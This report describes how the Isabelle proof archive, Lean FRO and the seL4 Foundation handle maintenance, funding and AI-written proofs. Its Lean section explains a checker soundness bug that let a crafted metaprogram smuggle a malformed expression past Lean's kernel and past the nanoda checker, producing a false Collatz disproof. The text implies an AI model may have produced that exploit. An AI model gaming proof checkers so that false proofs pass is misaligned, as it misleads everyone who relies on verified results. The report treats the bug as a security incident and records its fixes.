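1. A developer changes Isabelle or its basic library, and automatic tests rebuild nearly the whole Archive. By 2024 this often took one to two hours on a powerful server. A newer system spreads the work over eight machines and takes about 45 minutes.
2. Whoever broke an entry has to fix it, usually within a week or two.
3. Some weeks before the release, Isabelle's main engineer, Makarius Wenzel, announces a timetable. Wenzel and Klein then split off release copies of Isabelle and the Archive, and the developers avoid large changes while they deal with the remaining problems.
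4. Wenzel publishes the new Isabelle, and Klein publishes the matching Archive a few days later. Earlier versions of every entry remain available.

Wenzel (2019), in *Isabelle technology for the Archive of Formal Proofs with application to MMT*, describes this as pushing each change through to the entries that depend on it. Developers see early how much work a change will require. They also have to do that work, which *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) calls a self-imposed burden, and Eberl worries that it discourages them from improving Isabelle at all.

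This arrangement benefits authors greatly. *Incompatibilities between releases* (Haftmann, 2008) quotes a message recommending the Archive because entries there "get updated to latest Isabelle automagically." According to Eberl, proofs kept elsewhere soon stop working unless a company or a large research group maintains them. Eberl's example is Jeremy Avigad's formalization of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers grow.

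### How much breaks

In *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*, Luan, Sanan and colleagues measured the breakage that developers face by running old versions of the Archive, without repairs, on newer versions of Isabelle. When a proof step failed, their software skipped it and carried on, so that one failure would not hide later ones. They collected 12,079 failures over six combinations of versions. The table shows the three upgrades between consecutive releases, with the share of proof errors that Sledgehammer, Isabelle's built-in tool for finding proofs automatically, could fix.

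| Upgrade | Lines in the old Archive | Failures | Proof errors fixed by Sledgehammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2021-1 | 3.2 million | 3,007 | 5% |
| 2021-1 to 2022 | 3.6 million | 2,116 | 20% |
| 2022 to 2023 | 3.9 million | 1,886 | 54% |

That is one failure for every 1,100 lines in the first upgrade and one for every 2,100 in the last. Half of the failures were references to a fact that Isabelle could no longer find, often because somebody had renamed or removed it. Others were much harder to diagnose. For example, Isabelle2021-1 added some correct rules for simplifying the maximum of two numbers. A proof about a sequence then failed because the automatic tactic `auto` applied the new rules, reached a dead end and could not backtrack. Replacing `auto` with another tactic, `blast`, fixed the proof.

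Of the repairs that Luan and colleagues sampled, 36% were routine edits such as updating names, and 22% adjusted only the last step of an argument. Another 21% required someone to redo definitions and proofs. The study counts failures rather than hours, so it does not show how many person-years a release requires. Sledgehammer's rising success rate is encouraging, but Luan and colleagues caution that the failures may have differed between releases.

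AI agents now do this job for *Lean Pool*, the archive of independent Lean projects. In one recent upgrade, 97 of its 191 projects failed to compile. The agents repaired them, though the first round of repairs needed follow-up work. In an upgrade between two neighbouring test versions, only 3 of 148 projects failed. These figures count whole projects, so they are weak evidence of whether Lean upgrades break more proofs than Isabelle upgrades.

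### Two definitions of the same object

Suppose two authors each model a power grid as a Markov process, which moves randomly between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The first uses a table in which P(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The second gives each state i a probability distribution K(i) over the next state, which also works for continuous quantities such as voltage. Both definitions are correct, and the Archive could accept both entries.

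To apply a theorem from the first entry to an algorithm from the second, a third author has to prove that P(i, j) = K(i)({j}) for every pair of states and then translate each useful theorem. In Mathlib, a reviewer would probably have asked for one general definition with the table as a special case. The second contributor would have had more work and a longer wait, but the third would have had nothing to translate. Mizar's committee could accept both articles and merge the definitions later, if it had time.

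The Archive's rules encourage rival definitions. Authors may add to an entry, but a major change to existing material normally requires a new one. This protects anyone who has built on the old definition and leaves both versions in the Archive. Authors also keep their copyright, and it is polite to ask them before making substantial changes, so the editors have less freedom to merge material than Mizar's committee does.

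Similarly, material that belongs in the entry on polynomials in several variables is spread across half a dozen other entries, which import one another although none is about such polynomials. "It's bad, but not bad enough for anyone to actually clean up the mess," Eberl writes. Nobody gets a new publication for cleaning up. Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on Isabelle for decades, is the main person who regularly moves material to where it belongs.

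Most entries in the Archive are not used by any other entry. This need not be a failure, since many exist to let readers check a particular paper. But Huch (2022), in *Structure in Theorem Proving*, notes that material gets harder to find as the Archive grows, and an author who cannot find a lemma will prove it again. MacKenzie, Fleuriot and Vaughan (2021), in *An Evaluation of the Archive of Formal Proofs*, surveyed 30 users and found that long-term users were generally satisfied but wanted better navigation and search. The Archive has since gained a redesigned website and a search engine for theorems. In *DeepSeek experiment* (2025), Paulson suggested that language models might already be useful for spotting duplicates.

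### AI-written entries

Unlike Mathlib's, the Archive's submission guidelines have no rule about AI, so an AI-written proof faces the same tests as any other. Some editors use AI themselves. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent formalize two pen-and-paper proofs about how Isabelle should print types, one written by a human and the other by the agent. Two of the six authors are Archive editors, and the same six published an Archive entry on the subject that year.

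Paulson, also an editor, objects to treating AI-written proofs like the output of a compiler, which people run without reading. Paulson's *AI and Isabelle* describes an experiment in which Claude translated a 214-line geometry proof from another proof assistant into nearly 1,500 lines, which Paulson then cut to 900. In another, Claude translated the optional stopping theorem from Lean in a few hours with no human help. Roughly, the theorem is that no strategy for when to quit can beat a fair game, and it is closely related to the inequality behind the blackout bound. Paulson had "no idea whether it is correct." Since Isabelle checks the proofs, the doubt presumably concerns the definitions and the statement. Paulson advises authors to inspect such proofs and make them readable, but the Archive does not require this for entry.

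Editors may not be able to insist on it if submissions keep rising. The Archive of Formal Proofs lists at least 33 entries from 2026 by the same three authors. In its first two decades, the whole Archive added about 44 entries a year. It is not clear from the list whether AI wrote any of these proofs, but an editor has to read them either way.

### After Munich

The Archive's dependence on one university group became an urgent problem when Nipkow and Paulson retired. In January 2025, Paulson told the other developers in *An Isabelle Foundation?* (2025) that Munich was withdrawing its resources and that someone had suggested Isabelle would not survive much longer. Eberl reported later that year that Nipkow's group, which housed the test servers, would soon dissolve. Wenzel was still working on Isabelle but had no institutional support. Releases have continued, and in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes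 Isabelle2025-1*, Wenzel (2026) announced a replacement for the December 2025 version after users found a build option confusing.

Paulson proposed a foundation that would collect money from industry and hire people for necessary tasks. Amazon, which relies on Isabelle internally, had been pushing for one. It could be set up through the Linux Foundation, a large nonprofit that handles administration for open-source projects. Wenzel and Fabian Huch, the Archive's technical administrator, preferred an independent body, partly for fear that the Linux Foundation would dictate policy. Huch also did not want money for military projects. June Andronick had helped set up a foundation for the seL4 operating-system kernel through the Linux Foundation, and Paulson had the impression that she recommended doing the same. She corrected him, saying that this route made the start easier but brought financial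 constraints (Andronick (2025), *An Isabelle Foundation?*). When Eberl spoke, the developers had still not decided what kind of organization they wanted.

A foundation would solve only part of the problem. Paulson wrote that Isabelle needed a new host university whichever route it took, because many of its key developers had started as students and postdocs at Munich and Cambridge.

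## Lean FRO: a five-year nonprofit built around one tool

In 2023, Lean's developers set up Lean FRO, a focused research organization that employs engineers to work on Lean and plans to close after five years. They had looked for a new organization to host the project while it was still growing, whereas Isabelle's developers began discussing a foundation when their university support was already ending.

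### What a focused research organization is for

Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques proposed the FRO in 2020 for projects too large for one laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. An FRO typically lasts three to seven years and costs tens of millions of dollars. Convergent Research incubates FROs and acts as their parent organization. Lean FRO operates within Convergent Research and has its own board of directors and an advisory board.

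Lean had outgrown the usual academic arrangement. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, recalls in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that he and a graduate student were the two developers, and that both were writing papers. As the community grew, users began to expect a more polished product. Lean FRO's planned priorities for its first year included clearer error messages, better documentation and a package registry. As with other shared infrastructure, universities and companies had little reason to pay for this work.

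The model is spreading. ARIA, a British government research funder, has paid for a UK residency program for people who want to start FROs, and in 2026 the US National Science Foundation solicited proposals from independent research organizations.

### From Microsoft to a nonprofit

De Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013. He had already built Z3, a program that automatically decides whether logical formulas can be true. Z3 helped Microsoft find thousands of software defects, but it was less suited to proving whole programs correct, because a small edit to the code could break the automatic proof. In a June 2026 talk, Lean FRO (2026) gave this limitation as the reason for creating Lean, which was meant to combine automatic proof with proofs that people guide by hand. De Moura persuaded Microsoft to make Lean open source, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem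 Prover* (Hales, 2026).

For several years Sebastian Ullrich, then a student, was the only person besides de Moura adding code to Lean. In autumn 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean. A week later Convergent Research asked de Moura and Ullrich if they wanted to turn Lean into a new type of nonprofit. They founded Lean FRO in July 2023, the same year Ullrich defended his doctoral thesis on Lean 4.

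Simons Foundation International gave $5 million. In its first-year review, Lean FRO also thanked the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Richard Merkin and Founders Pledge. Alex Gerko also gave $5 million in 2025, and the AI company Harmonic made its first donation in February 2026. In July 2026 Amazon announced the largest single donation Lean FRO had received. The organization's timeline doesn't list the amount, but it presumably exceeded $5 million, since Gerko had already given that much.

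Lean FRO hired eleven people in its first year and employed 20 engineers by June 2026. At the rough figure of $200,000 per full-time employee used above for Mathlib, 20 engineers cost $4 million a year, which the Simons gift alone would cover for 15 months.

### Roadmaps and results

Lean FRO publishes a plan for each year, which makes it easier to judge than most research groups. Over the first year, monthly active users rose by 49%, university courses using Lean by 89% and packages by 372%. Lean was spreading, but these figures do not measure how much of that growth the nonprofit caused. Lean FRO had also wanted to track how many times longer a proof is in Lean than in prose, a ratio that often exceeded 20, to see whether formalizing was getting easier. The staff could not calculate the ratio reliably and looked for another measure.

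The same review admits that the team had been too slow to respond to users' new problems and to fix small annoyances, even though these annoyances had been a top priority. Lean FRO assigned more people to Mathlib in the second year because of its repeated slowdowns.

Lean FRO finished some of the work in its later plans and carried some forward. The table compares its roadmaps for its second year (August 2024 to July 2025) and third year (August 2025 to July 2026) with what followed.

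| Item | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `grind`, a tactic that completes many proofs automatically | Year 2 | Shipped in August 2025 |
| New code generator, which turns Lean programs into machine code | Year 2, if staff had time | In use by June 2025 |
| Standard library for programmers | Near-final version 1.0 by July 2026 | Basic modules due to come "close to stabilization" by February 2027 |
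| Code formatter | Year 3 | Due by February 2027 |
| New notation for step-by-step programs | Year 3 | Due for completion by February 2027 |
| Faster storage for short-lived data | Year 3 | Still at the design stage, with coding to start in early 2027 |

The delays matter more to programmers than to mathematicians. Someone who wants to write a verified grid controller in Lean needs a stable standard library.

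Staff also took on work that was not in the plans. To verify a program, a tool typically generates many small statements that together imply the specification, and Lean then has to prove each one. At a hackathon with Google in December 2025, proving these statements turned out to be a bottleneck. Andres Erbsen of Google reduced the problem to a toy program that repeatedly adds a variable to itself and subtracts it again. With Lean's existing methods, the computation needed for the proof grew faster than the length of the program. Lean FRO built a new framework, SymM, which kept the computation proportional to length for up to 1,000 repetitions.

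In preliminary tests, SymM also sped up Velvet, a program verifier built in Lean. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny, an older verification language, but with SymM it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. Lean FRO needs this speed for a joint project with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the Signal messaging protocol and the code that implements it.

### Why the plans now cover six months

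Lean FRO's latest roadmap covers only six months, from September 2026 to February 2027. The organization switched to a shorter roadmap because its field is "changing too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead."

Lean projects have quickly grown larger. In its second-year plan, Lean FRO aimed to prepare Mathlib for growth to 10 million lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean produced in 11 days. The human-written formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about 500,000 lines long, had taken about 20 person-years. In October, de Moura mentioned another Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines.

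AI has also changed what Lean FRO chooses to build. Users have often asked for a debugger, but Lean FRO has decided not to invest in one for now because AI agents are already good at finding bugs. It is turning a prototype tool that lets agents work with Lean into a supported product, and it has started three AI projects. The first is Tau Ceti, the library of AI-written mathematics. The second is Hex, a set of verified algebra programs for which staff write the specifications and AI agents write the code and proofs. The third is Palomar, a public registry that records exactly what each verified theorem states and which libraries it depends on.

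Shorter plans make sense when the assumptions behind a one-year plan can become outdated within a few months. They also make delays harder to see, because unfinished work can be moved to the next half-year plan.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The bug that let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 tested the Lean FRO as well as the software.

Lean users can define a new type of object by listing the ways to build one. For example, a tree might be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. To handle this definition, the checker generates an auxiliary type for lists of trees. A type can also have parameters that play no part in how its objects are built. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura explains that the checker dropped these unused parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked them. An attacker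 could hide a malformed expression in an unused parameter and use it to derive a contradiction.

Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the flaw to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean listed no suspicious axioms for the proof. Every statement follows from a contradiction, and Brossard warned that an attacker could prove any safety property a project required.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads users' code catches the malformed expression. The attack needed a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions straight to the checker. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also tamper with Lean's compiled files or memory, so the checker has to reject bad definitions by itself.

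Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to the checker on July 28, three days after Ramana Kumar published it. Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO reviewed de Moura's fix, and Lean FRO released a corrected version dated the same day. The postmortem followed on August 1. This fast response depended on having people whose job was to maintain Lean.

Lean FRO was less prepared to find bugs and receive reports of them. An outsider found this one. Another outsider, Patrick Hulin, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that Lean FRO fixed on July 22, according to its *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Brossard complained that Lean had no written security policy and no private channel on GitHub for reporting vulnerabilities. Kumar had already published the Collatz exploit, so private reporting would not have kept it secret, but it would give the developers time to fix the next vulnerability before attackers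 learned of it.

### What independent checkers add

The false proof got past nanoda, the main outside checker, because nanoda had its own bug in handling expressions that extract one part of a larger object. The proof contained a faulty expression of this kind in the place that the official checker skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

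A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official checker because its author had copied the official design for this part of the logic. Writing a checker in another language therefore gives limited protection if the programmer follows the original step by step.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checking is worth the resources it takes. He knew of no case in which an outside checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own checker missed. Isabelle can avoid storing complete proofs because its programming language allows only a small core of code to create theorems. Lean stores them so that other programs can recheck them, and storing them takes a lot of memory.

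De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains the best reply. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search the official checker for mistakes, and it found several more. Nanoda caught all of them. According to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, another bug, which Lean FRO fixed later, also got past nanoda, but the developers believed that lean4lean was unaffected. So the checkers have different weaknesses, and using several makes an attack harder. This is not quite the case Paulson asked for, because people and AI systems were looking for these bugs, and nanoda did not intercept a false proof that somebody already believed.

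By October, Lean came with four additional checkers and a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, that runs them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Hales makes a related point about Lean's logic, citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a similar logic into set theory with some extra axioms. Unlike Werner's result, which concerns only the logic, the con-leche proof also covers the program that implements it.

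Two risks remain. A bug in the official checker could in principle undermine the proof about con-leche, because that checker verified it. Lean's compiler or runtime could also introduce an error, as happened with lean-zip. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to appear in Rust's as well.

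Outsiders have submitted proof checkers to Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena*, a public testing site open to anyone. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. Nine accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the test suite. The official checker rejected all 97, as did nanoda and lean4lean. This is evidence that the three catch known tricks, but much weaker evidence that they would catch new ones.

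Better tools help only if people run them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A month later, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, warned that nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs. Lean FRO wants outside checking to become routine for every user, but de Moura concedes that the current method cannot handle the largest new proofs. The developers are working on a more compact file format and ways to recheck only what has changed.

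### After 2028

Lean FRO's five-year term began in July 2023 and ends in mid-2028. Since its first roadmap, Lean FRO has said it wants to become a foundation like those behind Rust and Linux. The second-year plan mentioned long-term funding and community support, but did not specify who the members would be, what they would pay or how they would share control. The third-year and current roadmaps do not mention the foundation. If Lean FRO waits until after February 2027 to set it up, it will have about 17 months left.

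The foundation will need paid staff, as well as holding a name and a bank account. Lean FRO invites outside contributions, but its first roadmap warned newcomers off several central parts of the system because changing them takes years of experience. Mathlib could fall back on its volunteers if its staff left, but far fewer people could take over Lean's compiler or checker. Keeping a team of the present size would require raising about $4 million a year, by the rough estimate above.

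Companies that use Lean, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are the obvious members of a foundation. But Amazon is already Lean's largest donor, and it employs the person with the most influence over Lean's design. De Moura is a vice president at Amazon Web Services as well as chief architect of Lean FRO (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). The current roadmap does not seem to serve only Amazon's needs, since it includes publishing tools for mathematicians and teachers and a way to use Lean from Python. Still, a foundation with several large members and written rules for technical decisions would protect users better than one person's good judgement.

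The broader criticism of the FRO model is that a proof assistant needs maintenance indefinitely. A deadline can focus a team and limits what donors commit to, but someone must still check for bugs, update libraries and answer users after it passes. Lean FRO has been adding to this work as its deadline approaches. Tau Ceti had more than three million lines by October 2026, and Palomar, which is meant to be an authoritative record of verified mathematics, will be of little use if it stops when the FRO does.

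## seL4: from a public research agency to a member-funded foundation

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the program at the heart of a computer that controls which other programs can use its memory and devices. In July 2009 a publicly funded Australian team finished a machine-checked proof, written in Isabelle, that the kernel's C code meets its specification. No one had done this for an operating-system kernel before. Australia's national science agency dropped the team in 2021. Since then seL4 has depended on a university, a company that its verification leaders founded, government contracts and a foundation that collects fees from members.

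If the power grid's neural controller, monitor and backup controller all ran on one computer, the kernel would have to stop an attacker who took over the neural controller from tampering with the other two.

### What the proofs cover

seL4 leaves file systems, device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. It manages permissions called capabilities, and a program can read a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability for doing so. This design keeps the kernel small. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, the 2009 version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the kernel.

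The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how they differ:

1. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or none.
2. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest.
3. In the C code, it does the same search with pointers and machine words.

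The team proved that every step the C code can take matches a step in the executable specification, and that every step there matches one the abstract specification allows. The C code therefore cannot do anything that the abstract specification rules out. It also cannot crash, loop forever or follow an invalid pointer, as long as the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware behave as the team assumed.

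Between 2011 and 2013 the team proved that, on 32-bit Arm processors, the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. It also proved two security properties, integrity (a program cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program cannot learn data without permission). *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) warns that the confidentiality proof does not rule out leaks through timing, because the models do not represent time. Both properties also depend on the permissions being set up correctly.

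### Twenty person-years of proof for two of code

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Verifying it took about 20, of which 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into the seL4 proof itself. The proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for every line of C. The team estimated that it could verify another kernel of this kind in 6 person-years, because the tools now existed. At $200,000 a person-year, the rough figure used above for Mathlib and Lean FRO, the original verification would cost about $4 million today and a second one $1.2 million.

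Students using the kernel for projects and other developers starting to adapt it to another processor had already found 16 defects in the C code. The proof then revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or missed cases, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The security proofs took less work because they built on the first proof. Klein and colleagues proved confidentiality for the short abstract specification and used the existing proof to carry the result down to the C code. This took 40.7 person-months, and they estimate that proving confidentiality directly for the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

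Even so, the team spent 18.5 of those months changing the abstract specification and repairing the 2009 proof, which had relied on the old version. The old specification let the scheduler pick any ready program, so a scheduler could base its choice on a secret, and so reveal it, without breaking the specification. The team had to remove that freedom to prove confidentiality.

### How one feature spreads through the proof

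Most of the effort in the original proof went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150 of them.

One feature added during the project shows why changes can be expensive. When one program asks another for a service, the second needs permission to answer. The team introduced a single-use "reply capability", which the kernel creates when the request arrives and deletes after the reply. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it spread through the proof in three stages:

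1. Creating or deleting a capability is safe only under many conditions, and the kernel had previously done both in a few tightly controlled places. It now did them during ordinary message passing, so the team had to prove the conditions for many new paths through the code.
2. Some of the conditions turned out to be false on those paths. The team had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants.
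3. Every operation has to preserve a changed invariant, so the team had to prove it again for the whole kernel, including code that nobody had touched.

All this took about one person-year, or 9% of the effort for the whole seL4-specific proof. By contrast, a new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Interrupts and separate address spaces took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. The number of lines changed is therefore a poor guide to the effort required, which depends more on how many invariants the change disturbs.

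Some results have lapsed altogether. The team once calculated an upper limit on how long seL4's operations could take. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* explains that the calculation relied on instruction timings that Arm no longer publishes for its newer processors. The kernel has also become more complex, and the analysis tool has lost its maintainers. A backup controller that has to act before a blackout needs such a limit, which the correctness proof does not provide.

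### The loss of CSIRO's support

The Trustworthy Systems group did the original seL4 proof at NICTA, a national research institute that later became part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In January 2020, CSIRO employed 34 of the group's 38 members. The group's leaders created the seL4 Foundation mainly because they thought it dangerous to depend on one organization, according to the foundation's chair, Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Foundation*. The foundation's board first met on March 18, 2020, and on April 7 the Linux Foundation (2020) announced that it would host the seL4 Foundation.

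On May 5, 2021, Heiser (2021) announced one of the group's larger results: CSIRO's researchers had extended the proof for RISC-V, an open processor design, down to the compiled program. CSIRO withdrew its backing for the group later that month.

The University of New South Wales (UNSW), where Heiser is a professor, kept the group going with temporary funding. The group had already shrunk to 26 members by January 2021. A year later it had 22, all at UNSW, and nine of them were new. Heiser counted ten former members who still worked on seL4 elsewhere and ten who no longer did. He called CSIRO's departure "a near-death experience for seL4" and thought the group would have scattered completely without UNSW.

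Leaders of the verification work founded a company, Proofcraft, which sells proof work and support. It was operating by October 2021, when the foundation's budget included contracts for it. According to Heiser, Proofcraft verifies the kernel while the university group researches the kernel and the software around it. People who left the group earlier had usually stopped working on seL4, so Heiser saw some benefit in having experienced developers spread across several employers.

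The foundation was far too small to replace CSIRO. In Heiser's comparison of seL4 budgets for 2022, it accounted for 4% of the money, UNSW's group for 15% and an emerging industry consortium for 81%. The crisis may have helped it raise funds, though. In June 2021 the seL4 Foundation (2021) expected to have about $262,000 in total by the end of the year, before expenses, but it carried $339,715 into 2022 after expenses.

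### What the membership fees pay for

While the Linux Foundation hosted it, the seL4 Foundation charged ordinary members between $3,000 and $30,000 a year, depending on how many people they employed. Premium members paid $100,000 and received a seat on the board. Nonprofits and government bodies could join for free but had no vote.

The Linux Foundation kept 9% for administration. If the seL4 Foundation spent nothing on anything else, funding one proof engineer at the same $200,000 a year would take 74 of the smallest paying members, 8 of the largest ordinary members or 3 premium members. At $120,000, which the seL4 Foundation budgeted for a contractor working on support for the Rust programming language, it would take about 40% fewer members.

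In October 2021 the board set aside $100,000 for verification without deciding which proof to spend it on. The seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 7th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2022) record the decision, taken by early March 2022, to spend it on a version of the kernel called MCS (mixed-criticality systems). MCS lets programs share a processor without the less critical ones using up time that the critical ones need. Proofcraft had already linked the abstract and executable specifications of MCS, and the money paid for it to start on the C code. At the assumed rate, $100,000 pays for half a person-year of work.

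Two smaller proof projects brought the verification budget for 2022 to $176,000, or 30% of planned spending. It has not been that high in any of the board's later budgets.

| Year | Membership income | Planned spending | Of which verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $449,540 received by October, from all sources | $592,502 | $176,000 |
| 2023 | $314,026 | $480,000 | none, apart from $25,000 for automated tests |
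| 2024 | $336,700 | $431,500 | none |
| 2025 | $250,250 | $453,600 | none |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 are revised forecasts from late in each year. The seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 9th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2022) still listed $200,000 for verification in 2023, but in the lowest of three priority groups, to be spent only if enough income arrived. The board later reduced this to $25,000. By September 2023 it had cut it to zero, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 11th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2023).

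Members' fees still help pay for upkeep, which, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Become a Member*, includes rerunning all the proofs and tests whenever someone changes the code. The fees also support an annual conference, a chief executive, a coordinator and two contractors, one for Rust and one who handles tests and proposed code changes. Rerunning the proofs shows when a change has broken one, but the budgets contain no separate money for repairing it.

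Income also depends heavily on a few large members. The seL4 Foundation expected $359,450 in membership fees for 2025, but its *DRAFT Minutes of the 14th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2025) put the likely total $109,200 lower, a shortfall slightly larger than one premium member's fee.

Three of the foundation's board members have ties to organizations it hires. Heiser, Gerwin Klein and June Andronick hold board seats until March 2030 as founders of seL4. Heiser works at UNSW, Klein and Andronick have an interest in Proofcraft, and Andronick is also the foundation's chief executive. The minutes record their conflicts of interest whenever the board discusses budget items that would go to either organization. So few people can do this work that the foundation would struggle to find an independent supplier.

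### The move to Switzerland

Every member of the seL4 Foundation also had to join the Linux Foundation, so a company with 50 employees paid $8,000 a year, including $5,000 for Linux Foundation membership. The two organizations had few members in common, so most companies had no other reason to pay that fee. seL4 International (2025), the new legal entity, gives this as the main reason for leaving in the papers for its first board meeting, and says the requirement made members harder to recruit and keep. These may be the financial constraints Andronick had in mind when she warned Isabelle's developers about the Linux Foundation in January 2025.

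The board encouraged the plan in July 2025 and added $25,000 to the budget for legal and tax advice. The new association's board, then only the three founders, adopted its rules by email on November 4. Two weeks later, Andronick (2025) told the Linux Foundation in *heads-up regarding seL4 Foundation memberships cancellations* that members would not renew for 2026 and that seL4 would use up its remaining money there within a year. The association chose Switzerland for its neutrality and its established rules for international nonprofits. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V processor design, had done the same.

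The table shows membership fees before and after the move. The last two columns give the number of members of each size needed to pay for one proof engineer at $200,000, after deducting the 9% charge from the old fees. The new fees are converted to dollars at the June 2025 exchange rate.

| Employees | Old fee | Old fee with Linux Foundation membership | New fee in Swiss francs | Members per engineer, old | Members per engineer, new |
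|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | $3,000 | $8,000 | 2,500 ($3,070) | 74 | 66 |
| 21–99 | $3,000 | $8,000 | 4,000 ($4,912) | 74 | 41 |
| 100–499 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 10,000 ($12,280) | 22 | 17 |
| 500–4,999 | $20,000 | $35,000 | 20,000 ($24,559) | 11 | 9 |
| 5,000 or more | $30,000 | $50,000 | 35,000 ($42,979) | 8 | 5 |
| Premium | $100,000 | $105,000–120,000 | 100,000 ($122,797) | 3 | 2 |

Ordinary members now pay less in total, while seL4 receives more from each of them. The extra revenue may not fund proofs. seL4 International expected a moderate rise, enough to cover services that the Linux Foundation used to provide, and hoped new members would bring further growth. The foundation announced at least five new members in 2026, but three (the Australian National University, Riverside Research and the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC) joined as associates, who pay nothing.

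The approved 2026 budget of $429,520 has no verification item either. But it covers only the money left at the Linux Foundation and some conference income, so it does not show how the Swiss association will use its new fees.

At its first meeting in 2020, the foundation's board worried that someone might modify the kernel and still advertise it as verified. The foundation uses the seL4 trademark to prevent this. CSIRO, the previous owner, agreed to transfer the trademark to the Linux Foundation. The new association's first minutes still list a Linux Foundation company as the owner.

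### Who pays for new proofs

Governments and large customers have paid for most of the major proofs since 2018. The German company HENSOLDT Cyber gave Trustworthy Systems several million dollars over two years to adapt seL4 to RISC-V and verify it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *1st Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2020). At the 2025 level, membership fees would take eight years to reach even $2 million. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre paid for the correctness proof on 64-bit Arm processors, and in 2024 it was funding work on multicore processors. Germany's cybersecurity research agency, the Cyberagentur, supports two projects that include improvements to seL4.

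The MCS proof shows how long a proof can take when no single funder commits to all of it. After the foundation's $100,000 ran out, a donation from XCalibyte, a member company, let Proofcraft set up the framework for about 500 C functions. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the seL4 Foundation then appealed for more money to finish the proof. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later funded a team that included Proofcraft and had the MCS proof among its aims. Proofcraft completed the correctness proof on RISC-V in 2026, four years after the foundation's first payment, and is adapting it to 64-bit Arm with DARPA's support.

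DARPA also paid for proofs for more circuit boards, which David Hardin, a member of the foundation's board from the aerospace industry, had asked the foundation to fund in early 2022. His request included the popular Raspberry Pi. Klein replied that the proof framework would need fundamental changes first.

A proof for one board did not automatically apply to a board with different settings, because the proof tools read the C code only after another program has filled in the settings. For example, the kernel checks whether an interrupt's number is greater than a constant called `maxIRQ`, but on one board the tools read the number 187 instead of that name. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) describes how to write the code so that it keeps the name, which lets the proof cover any value that meets certain conditions. Klein lists proofs for three Arm boards in 2024 and for all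 23 in September 2025.

### Hardware that still lacks proofs

Proof coverage is much thinner on RISC-V and x86. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists several RISC-V boards, but only one, the HiFive Unleashed, has a verified configuration. No 32-bit x86 version has one. For 64-bit x86, which most servers use, the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only a correctness proof, and that proof excludes the optimized code for common messages. Nobody has yet proved integrity or confidentiality on 64-bit x86.

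Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in the second half of 2026, after the proofs of correctness and integrity. The proof that the compiled program matches the C code exists only for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, so 64-bit Arm users still have to trust their compiler.

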